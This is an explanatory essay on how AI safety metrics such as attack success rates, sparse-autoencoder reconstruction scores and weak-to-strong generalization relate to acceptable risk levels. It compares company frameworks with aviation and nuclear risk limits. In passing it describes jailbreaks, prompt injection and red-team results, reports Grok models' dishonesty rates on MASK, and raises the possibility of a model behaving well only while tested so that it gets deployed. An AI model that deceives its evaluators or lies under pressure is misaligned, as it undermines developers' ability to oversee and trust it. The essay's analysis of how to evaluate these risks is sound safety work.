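# Linking safety metric values to acceptable risk levels

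## What the metrics measure and what acceptable risk means

A company that builds AI systems has to decide before each release whether the system is safe enough to use. Much of the evidence comes from safety metrics, which measure how well a safety technique works. In a test, 1% of attacks on a model might succeed. A tool for inspecting a model's internal workings might reach an explained variance of 90%. A method for training a strong model under a weak supervisor might recover 97% of the performance otherwise lost to weak supervision.

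These three scores all sound good, but they aren't enough to tell us whether a system is safe enough. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote of Claude Opus 4.5 that a 1% success rate for attacks on a web-browsing agent "still represents meaningful risk". Another developer could accept the same rate for a different product, and both could be right, because the harm depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage each successful one does.

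### Attack success rate

The attack success rate comes from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model complies with something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. A judge (a person, a keyword rule or another model) marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker.

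The rate is a share, but a share of what? As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the name suggests the fraction of attacks that work, while the published figure is usually the fraction of attack goals that the attacker reaches. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the common formula, which in words is:

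attack success rate = (goals with at least one success within K attempts) / (all goals tested)

If a scenario counts as a success when any of K attempts succeeds, raising K can increase the attack success rate but can't lower it. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of 10 scenarios, and 10 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across four scenarios. The attack success rate is then 1% per attempt and 40% per scenario.

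The system card (the document of test results that accompanies a new model) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 gives both figures. But its per-scenario rates for the coding and browser tests are not comparable, because the attacker gets 200 attempts per scenario in the coding tests and 10 in the browser tests.

A third unit is the campaign of k attempts, which is closer to how a determined attacker behaves. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then:

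chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% over 90 attempts. They add that the formula may not describe attackers who adapt, or requests that differ in difficulty. The 10 scenarios above show how much differences in difficulty matter. The formula predicts a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts, but the actual figure was 40% because no attempt succeeded in six of the scenarios.

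The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, for single attempts, the expected measured rate is the true rate times the fraction of harmful responses the judge flags, plus the share of responses that are harmless times the fraction of those it wrongly flags. When the true rate is low, the second term can be much larger than the first. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the expected measured rate is 1% even when no attack succeeds.

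### Explained variance and loss recovered

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks one of these lists into a few components from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the list from them. Researchers hope that each component stands for a concept a person can recognise.

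Explained variance measures how good the rebuilding is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write it as one minus the residual variance over the total variance:

explained variance = 1 − E[‖a − â‖²] / Var(a)

Here a is the original vector, â is the reconstruction, and E is the average over many samples. The numerator is the average squared error, and the denominator is the total variance of the original activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. For example, if the total variance were 200 and the average squared error were 20, the explained variance would be 1 − 20/200, or 0.90. Researchers do not all use this formula, as Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research has warned, so two tools with a reported explained variance of 90% may not be equally accurate.

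Loss recovered measures something closer to behaviour, namely how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. The yardstick is cross-entropy loss, a penalty for poor predictions of the next word, where lower is better. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes three runs over the same text. The first uses the original activations, the second puts the reconstruction in their place, and the third sets the activations at that layer to zero as a baseline. Then:

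loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original, and 0 means it predicts no better than with the layer zeroed. For example, if the loss is 3.0 with the original, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with the layer zeroed, the score is (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 0.96. Against a baseline with a loss of 4.0 instead of 8.0, the same reconstruction would score 0.80.

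Neither number counts failures. An explained variance of 0.90 leaves a tenth of the variation unexplained. That tenth may be noise, or it may contain the one pattern a safety monitor needed to detect.

### Performance gap recovered

The third metric belongs to research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study the problem by analogy, with a weak model in the role of the human. They first train the weak model on correct answers and let it label new examples. They then train a strong model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Finally they train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, and its score is the ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

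PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A student that scores 79.4% on a test has a PGR of 19.4/20, or 0.97, if its weak supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80% (these figures are again illustrative). A PGR of 1 means that the student reached the ceiling despite weak supervision. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, notes that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0.

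PGR is a ratio of differences, so the same PGR can correspond to very different error rates for users. The student in the example has a PGR of 0.97 and is wrong 20.6% of the time. On another task with a weak score of 95% and a ceiling of 99%, a student scoring 98.88% would also have a PGR of 0.97 but would be wrong about 1.1% of the time. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct answers, which, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, nobody would have for the superhuman systems that motivate the research.

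### Risk, tolerance and exposure

None of these formulas includes harm, but acceptable risk is about harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) starts from the definition in international safety standards, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability has to be given per period or per some other unit of activity, because almost any accident becomes likely over a long enough period. US aviation rules use flight-hours, and British nuclear regulation uses plant-years.

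A risk tolerance is the level of harm, given as likelihood and severity over a period, that a system must not exceed. A hypothetical tolerance for a company's email assistant is "no more than a 1-in-100 chance per year that attackers steal over $1 million through it". In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets this criterion at the planning stage, then analyses the system's risk and compares it with the criterion. Setting the criterion first matters because a developer who has already seen the test score can always choose a tolerance that the score meets. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the system again, so the tolerance applies to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

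To estimate that risk, the developer needs a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm, by which steps and with which resources. In one that Ziosi and colleagues sketch, a moderately resourced criminal group plants ransomware by using AI to collect email addresses at small firms, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. They also warn that the term is used in two ways. In cybersecurity, a threat model covers dangers to a system, such as prompt injection, but people who work on AI risk often mean dangers that the system poses to others, such as the ransomware attack.

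The developer also needs to know the exposure, which is how often the deployed system encounters situations where it could fail. Tests tend to exclude exposure by design. For the browser tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always views the attack. This is a sensible way to measure resistance, but it doesn't show how often a browsing agent lands on a malicious page in an ordinary week.

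The sufficiency threshold is the value of a safety metric at which the remaining risk is at or below the risk tolerance. It is specific to the metric and the deployment, so the same model can have different thresholds in two products.

### From a metric value to harm

Finding out whether a score meets its threshold takes a chain of estimates. The developer begins with the metric value and estimates from it the failure rate in actual use. Multiplying by the exposure gives the number of failures, and multiplying again by the average harm per failure gives the expected harm, which the developer then compares with the tolerance:

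expected harm per year = failure rate in use × exposure per year × average harm per failure

The table shows one assistant, with one test result, in two deployments. All the figures are illustrative, and for simplicity the tolerance is a limit on expected loss.

| Step | Internal office tool | Public browsing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate in the test, per attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate in use, per attack met | 0.5% | 0.5% |
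| Exposure: attacks met per year | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures per year | 1 | 5,000 |
| Average harm per failure | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Risk tolerance per year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Within the tolerance? | Yes | No |

The test supplied only the first row. Even the second row, where the example halves the rate, requires a judgement about attackers. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, since the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts. Real attackers, it says, usually do not know the target deployment and risk detection each time they try again. This gives reason to expect a lower rate in use. Tests built on a fixed list of known attacks underestimate the rate instead, because a model can resist every attack on the list and still fail against a new one.

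Expected harm is a simplification. Five thousand thefts of $1,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion disaster both have an expected harm of $5 million a year, but few people would find them equally acceptable. A tolerance should therefore state likelihood and severity separately.

The three metrics differ in how directly they relate to harm. An attack success rate is a failure rate, but one measured in a laboratory. PGR can be converted into an error rate if the weak and ceiling scores are known, but someone must still work out which errors cause harm. Explained variance doesn't measure failures, so a developer would first need evidence about which failures a tool that reconstructs 90% of the variance would miss. Ziosi and colleagues write more generally that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk". The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, calls this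 problem the "evaluation gap".

Researchers still have good reason to publish these numbers, because they usually want to know whether a technique is improving, and a distorted measurement can be good enough for that. If a test's attacks work half as often as real ones, two models that score 2% and 1% would really fail at 4% and 2%, but the test would still rank them correctly. However, a developer with a sufficiency threshold of 1.5% would deploy the second model by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even a comparison requires both rates to estimate the same quantity, which rules out comparing a single-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate.

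In interpretability, a good metric value may not mean that a method is useful in practice. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, complain that most earlier work judged progress by "proxy metrics with unclear practical relevance". They regard good reconstruction with few components as necessary but not sufficient. They note that, in theory, an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could use a single component at a time and reconstruct every activation perfectly (an explained variance of 1), yet give no meaningful insight into the model.

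## Thresholds in use today and where their numbers come from

A few organisations have published metric values that they treat as good enough. The best-known values lack the estimates of exposure and harm that a sufficiency threshold needs, and most developers of the most capable models publish no such values.

### xAI's two limits

xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, gives the clearest numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 allowed a system to be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark.

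The restricted queries belong to an internal test set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The framework lists the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should withhold detailed help, such as planning an attack or getting round supply controls. It also describes the harm that most concerns xAI as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. So xAI had a threat model, a severity and a metric value, but no calculation connecting them. It gave no estimate of how many people would ask such questions with an attack in mind, how much an answer would help them, or how many more deaths to expect at an answer rate of 5% than at 1%.

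Even the meaning of "1 in 20" is unclear, because xAI did not specify whether the limit covers jailbreaks. If it covers only plain requests, we can learn little from it about determined attackers. By the formula for repeated attempts, a user who tries twenty rewordings, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A low average success rate across jailbreaks can also include one that always works, and a user who finds it will always get an answer.

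In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter that screens incoming requests missed 3% of restricted biology queries, and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. The filter alone would meet the 1-in-20 limit for plain requests, but its miss rate for biology queries with a prompt injection was four times the limit. The model can still refuse requests that the filter misses. If it refused nine in ten of them (an illustrative figure), the whole system would answer 2% of the biology queries with a prompt injection, which is within the limit. The card contains neither the combined rate nor any reference to the limit, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4.1 met it.

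The MASK limit concerns a different danger, loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct an AI system or shut it down. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one item, the model is told to act as a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a would-be visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the question neutrally to find out what the model believes. If the model has a consistent belief and tells the visitor the opposite, the answer counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies.

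Critics of the framework argued that this has almost nothing to do with loss of control. In their view, a model that invents mammoths because its instructions push it to sell tickets is being too obedient, while the model to worry about pursues its own goals and might answer honestly throughout a test so that its developer deploys it. They added that 50% would be far too high even on a relevant test, particularly since the remaining answers need not be honest. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%; the rest were evasions and similar responses.

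The objection about relevance seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it is more damaging than the one about the number.

A developer can tighten a loose limit on a relevant test, but even a dishonesty rate of zero on MASK would not rule out that a model behaves well only during testing. xAI acknowledged in the same framework that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

xAI broke the limit within a week. The framework carries the date August 20, and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated August 26, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that it built the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general-purpose assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It also judged the overall risk low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. Both are sensible considerations, and a real risk model would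 include them as exposure and severity. But the rule in the framework had no exemption for coding models, and xAI noted in the same card that people could use this one for general chat.

Later models came in under 50%, although xAI changed the test along the way.

| Model | Date of model card | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
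| Grok 4.1 (with reasoning) | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK with corrected grading | 1.9% |

Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point, but with 1,000 questions, chance alone can move such a result by about three points in either direction. The 1.9% for Grok 4.6 comes from a version of the test that, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. That change answers part of the criticism, since the zoo assistant may be playing a role, but it also means the 1.9% is not comparable with the old limit of 50%.

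### How the limits appeared and disappeared

The 50% figure first appeared as a placeholder in xAI's draft framework of February 2025, which gave the MASK threshold as "<X%", with "e.g. <50%" underneath. Six months later, xAI adopted 50% as the actual threshold, having published no reasoning in the meantime.

The draft also had example thresholds for tests of dangerous knowledge, each next to a reference score:

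| Test | Example threshold | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory problems) | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best model |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4% for experts |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50% | 79% for experts |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% for a leading model |

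Every example threshold is below its reference score, which suggests that xAI started from what experts or existing models could do and picked a rounder, lower number. Expert performance is a reasonable level at which to start worrying, because a model that is worse than a virologist at solving laboratory problems can't fully replace one. However, we can't tell from this comparison how much more likely an attack becomes when a model scores 30% instead of 15%, and xAI did not explain why it chose 15% over 10% or 20%.

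The August framework kept none of these capability thresholds. It did contain two limits, which lasted until the following summer. In December 2025 xAI (2025) reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and kept both limits word for word, but replaced its definition of catastrophe with the one in California law. The old definition started at more than 100 deaths. The new one covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If xAI had derived the 1-in-20 limit from the harm it wanted to prevent, it should have recalculated the limit when it adopted a stricter definition of that harm. The unchanged wording suggests that xAI never based the limit on that harm.

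The version that took effect on June 30, 2026 has neither limit and does not mention MASK. Instead, xAI (2026) describes a procedure for modeling each risk, estimating the probability and severity of harm, and applying acceptance criteria with a safety margin. This is much closer to a proper derivation than anything in the earlier versions. But xAI does not disclose the "risk tiers" it refers to, the acceptance criteria, or the size of the margin, so outsiders cannot check a release against them.

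In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge and concludes that it would give limited help to someone already trained. The June framework, which xAI cites for those thresholds, contains no such numbers, so it is unclear what score would be too high. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the expert score in the draft. xAI measured this without safeguards, whereas the draft thresholds seem to have applied with safeguards in place, so the score does not show that Grok 4.6 would have failed the old standard.

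### Limits set by comparison with other systems

Another way to choose a cut-off is to ask how a system compares with its peers. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does this in AILuminate, which it released in December 2024. The benchmark sends a chat system thousands of hazardous prompts and measures the violation rate, the share of responses that break its safety rules. MLCommons then converts the rate into one of five grades, mostly by comparing it with the rate of a reference system built from openly available models:

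| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very good | Less than half the reference |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |

These grades help a buyer choose between two chatbots, but they don't show whether either one is safe enough. If the reference system had a violation rate of 2%, a chatbot with the same rate would be "good". If MLCommons then replaced the reference with one at 1%, that chatbot would become "fair", although it would cause as much harm as before.

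Only the top grade has a fixed limit, and that limit doesn't depend on exposure either. A service that receives a billion hazardous requests a year could give almost a million violating responses and still be graded "excellent".

Developers also compare new models with their own earlier ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) concludes that, with safeguards, the model does not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations". Some of the card's results seem to conflict with this conclusion. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against AI agents, the attack success rate was 33%, compared with 5% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. (xAI does not state how many attempts each scenario allowed, and its test settings may have changed.) On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out plainly malicious tasks, the compliance rate rose from 14% to 30%. Dishonesty fell. Without a common measure of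 harm, we cannot tell whether the improvement in honesty makes up for the worse results on the other two tests.

xAI also reasoned that Grok 4.20 would not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it did not exceed the current frontier of hacking ability. There is a real argument here, since a criminal who can already use an equally capable model gains little from another. But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising while each release looks acceptable next to the one before.

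### Capability levels in words

Most large developers set thresholds by describing the abilities that would make a model dangerous, rather than by using metric values. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies and identifies capability thresholds as one of the common elements. A company usually has to add safeguards when its model crosses one of these thresholds.

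The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July 2026. One of its thresholds is reached when a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "significantly".

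Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere in the policy. It would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if models could replace all its research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. These numbers make the capability easier to recognise, but they don't set a limit on tolerable harm once a model has it. The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise describe risk in words: expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely".

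The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and then lists the abilities a model would need. A model is "high" risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios. It can reach "critical" if deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta has no way to mitigate the risk. Meta then requires safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". Working from harm back to the model is the right order, but in the last step two executives judge what counts as substantial.

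OpenAI relies on judgement too. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model. It based this on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments.

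The Astra case shows an advantage of thresholds stated in words. Experts could weigh surprising results at once, without waiting for a benchmark to cross a set line, and the wording "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety. The weakness is in the safeguards that follow. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, meaning how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

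Google DeepMind organises its framework around critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some domains with version 3.1. Google DeepMind (2025) describes risk assessments that end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Making these determinations is an important step, but it does not give others a risk tolerance they could apply to the same evidence.

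An assessment published in December 2025 scored company frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have since revised their frameworks, so their scores apply to earlier versions. But xAI's revision removed its only two numerical limits, and Anthropic's current thresholds are still mostly qualitative.

The same gap exists for single metrics. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk, but it did not name a rate that would be low enough.

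### Why derived thresholds are missing

Part of the explanation is that aviation regulators can check a tolerated accident rate against millions of flights, while AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes. xAI argued in its August 2025 framework that risk management is harder for AI than for aerospace because people use the models in so many ways, and that outsiders can report little misuse because most conversations are private. It also called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

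Meta's framework covers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could currently cause in the same way without general-purpose AI. This focuses the framework on the danger AI adds, but it also means there are no past events of this kind to count. Any estimate has to come from related incidents, experiments and expert opinion.

Attackers also adapt, so a measured rate can go out of date soon after a release. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not guaranteeing that its safeguards will always meet its own recommendations. Even at a given time, the rate depends on which attacks are used. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the success rate of xAI's standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, while the success rate on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Under a limit of 1%, Grok 4.6 would pass the first test and fail the second, and we would need a threat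 model to judge which test better resembles the attacks it will face.

The models change quickly as well. Anthropic wrote that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations for the same reason, and calls the evaluation of AI models "a nascent science". These are good reasons not to fix a benchmark score years ahead, but weaker reasons not to state a risk tolerance, because a tolerated number of deaths or dollars lost per year does not depend on which benchmark is current. A company could keep the tolerance and recalculate the metric value for each model.

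Anthropic has another reason, which does apply to the tolerance itself. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that the total risk depends on all developers, and that if only the careful ones stopped, the least careful would set the pace of development. It therefore separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. This argument concerns what a company should do when its risk exceeds a tolerance, and the company can still state a tolerance and report how far its risk exceeds it.

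The remaining obstacle, which companies have little reason to put in writing, is that stating a tolerance means announcing how likely a disaster they are prepared to accept. xAI's definitions of catastrophe gave a number of deaths but no probability, so they were not tolerances. Its experience is also unlikely to encourage other companies to publish numbers. xAI published two, exceeded one within a week, drew criticism for both that number and the breach, and removed both numbers within a year. It is much harder to show that a company has breached a threshold defined by words like "substantially".

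## Choosing the level of risk to be tolerated

For decades, regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have published the highest probability of disaster they will accept. AI companies avoid publishing such a number. Choosing it is the first step in deriving a sufficiency threshold. No test can determine it, because accident statistics can show how many people die under a given rule, but not how many deaths are worth accepting in exchange for flights, electricity or AI systems.

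Regulators accept very different likelihoods for accidents that kill the same number of people. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. These limits range from 1 in a million per year, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion per year, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of the gap may exist because a transport network involves more activity than a single tunnel, but a factor of 100,000 probably also reflects how cautious each authority chose to be.

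### One in a billion per flight hour

In US aviation, the limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, has a scale on which more serious failures must be rarer:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
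| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA traces the last figure to the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such hazards should cause less than 1 severe accident per 10 million flight hours on Concorde. Checking every hazard against a combined limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which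 is 1 per billion flight hours.

Most of this is arithmetic and engineering judgement. The regulators made the value judgement at the start, when they took the existing accident rate as the maximum they would accept. The limit of 1 in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the overall chance of a crash, and the accident rate it was derived from was a thousand times higher.

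The FAA also does not rely on calculated probabilities alone. It generally does not allow a single failure to lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It also does not accept a calculated probability of 1 in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA concluded that nobody could determine the probabilities because too many different events can lead to an evacuation, so it asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

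### The British nuclear limits

British nuclear regulation has two limits with a wide band between them. The approach goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the inquiry called for official guidelines on tolerable risk and argued that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

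*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the current figures. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues give the public limits "per plant-year", and Ziosi and colleagues repeat this, but ONR gives them as one person's risk per year. The unit matters because someone living near two reactors could face twice the limit if it applied to each reactor separately.

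Between the two limits, risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This is usually interpreted to mean that the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. As a hypothetical example, if a safeguard would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, an operator might have to install it at a cost of $2 million a year, but not at $100 million.

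Under ALARP, an operator must reduce risk where reasonably practicable, even if it is already below the upper limit. This legal duty comes before the two limits, which guide ONR's inspectors but have no legal status. An existing plant above the upper limit should keep running only if its operator can show that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term. Below the lower limit, inspectors don't seek further improvements.

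ALARP's drawback is its vagueness, and critics also blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. The principle dates from a 1974 British law, yet in February 2026 the government was still issuing principles for applying it, nine of them according to ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). The nuclear limits are also under review. ONR's consultation document (2026) replaces "numerical targets" with "risk indicators", and the final version is expected in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

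A limit on one person's risk doesn't distinguish between a hundred separate deaths and one accident that kills a hundred people. ONR therefore has a separate measure for accidents with 100 or more deaths, with an upper level of 1 in 100,000 per year for a site and a lower level of 1 in 10 million. The Dutch nuclear regulator goes further. By the formula that Koessler and colleagues quote, it lowers the accepted likelihood a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. It deliberately treats one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths. Anyone setting a tolerance for AI catastrophes has to decide whether to do the same.

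### At least as good as the old system

The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (from the French for "globally at least as good") sets tolerable risk without a numerical limit by requiring that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues compare this with how AI developers measure new models against a baseline.

The rule still contains a value judgement, since it assumes that the existing level of risk is acceptable. It works well for a new railway line, because the old lines have accident records and do the same job. With AI, even a straightforward replacement can be hard to judge. If human assistants fall for 3% of fraudulent emails and an AI assistant falls for 1%, the AI is safer per email. But if fraudsters respond by sending 1,000 emails instead of 100, the number of successful frauds rises from 3 to 10.

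Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly choose a level of risk by looking at the risks people accept in activities such as driving, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to copy, which may be why several industries use the same limit of 1 in a million per year for an individual's death. Few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators did, using aviation revenues to estimate how much benefit society requires in return for one expected death. For AI, company revenue would leave out much of the benefit, such as scientific discoveries that others build on.

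### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The aviation and nuclear limits are absolute: they cap the total risk from a failure condition or a site. AI developers often assess marginal risk instead, which is the increase over some baseline. This is reasonable for many threats, because a developer is responsible only for the risk its model adds. Criminals, for example, were attacking hospitals' computers long before they had chatbots. When AI creates a new danger, the baseline is zero, so marginal and absolute risk are the same.

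Koessler and colleagues also favour using marginal risk for threats that already exist, but they want the increase expressed in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The choice of baseline is harder. Ziosi and colleagues list several that developers use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. xAI compared Grok 4.20 with earlier models, and under such a rule the total risk can keep rising. The table shows how fast the yearly chance of a major cyberattack could rise from 1% under three possible rules. The figures are illustrative, and each release adds as much risk as the rule permits.

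| Releases so far | Each release may add 0.1 percentage points | Each release may add a tenth of the current risk | All releases together may add 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 5.0% | 45% | 1.1% |

All three rules allow the same first release. Five developers each releasing four models a year would reach the last row of the table in two years. Real risk would probably grow more slowly than the table shows, because a new model often replaces an old one and defenders use AI too. But neither of the first two rules would prevent it from growing as fast as the table shows.

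Using competitors' models as the baseline can also lead every company to overlook a real increase in risk. Suppose that five companies offer equally capable models, any one of which would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, since attackers could use the other four. Each model's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the five together have doubled the risk. Koessler and colleagues worry about a similar effect with future models, where each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

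A fixed baseline avoids both problems. Regulators could estimate the risk for a year before capable AI models were available, then cap the total increase from all models. The estimate would become more speculative as AI affected more of society, but a fixed baseline would still be better than one that rises with the risk it is supposed to limit.

### Dividing a tolerance into budgets

A single cap for everyone is of little use to a developer assessing one threat from one model. It needs a share of the cap, or a risk budget, like the one each failure condition received in the Concorde calculation. The next table shows how the cap could be divided for AI. The starting figure and all the shares are invented.

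| What the tolerance covers | Division | Highest accepted chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| All disasters caused by AI with 100 or more deaths | Chosen by society | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, after setting half aside for unforeseen threats | ÷ 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One of five developers | ÷ 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One of the developer's two models | ÷ 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| One of four threats, such as biological weapons | ÷ 4 | 1 in 80,000 |

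If all five developers instead applied the original 1 in 1,000 to every threat from every model, there would be 40 separate allowances. Together they could permit a risk of up to 4% a year, 40 times what society had agreed to. Adding the allowances is cautious because the chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the disasters share causes.

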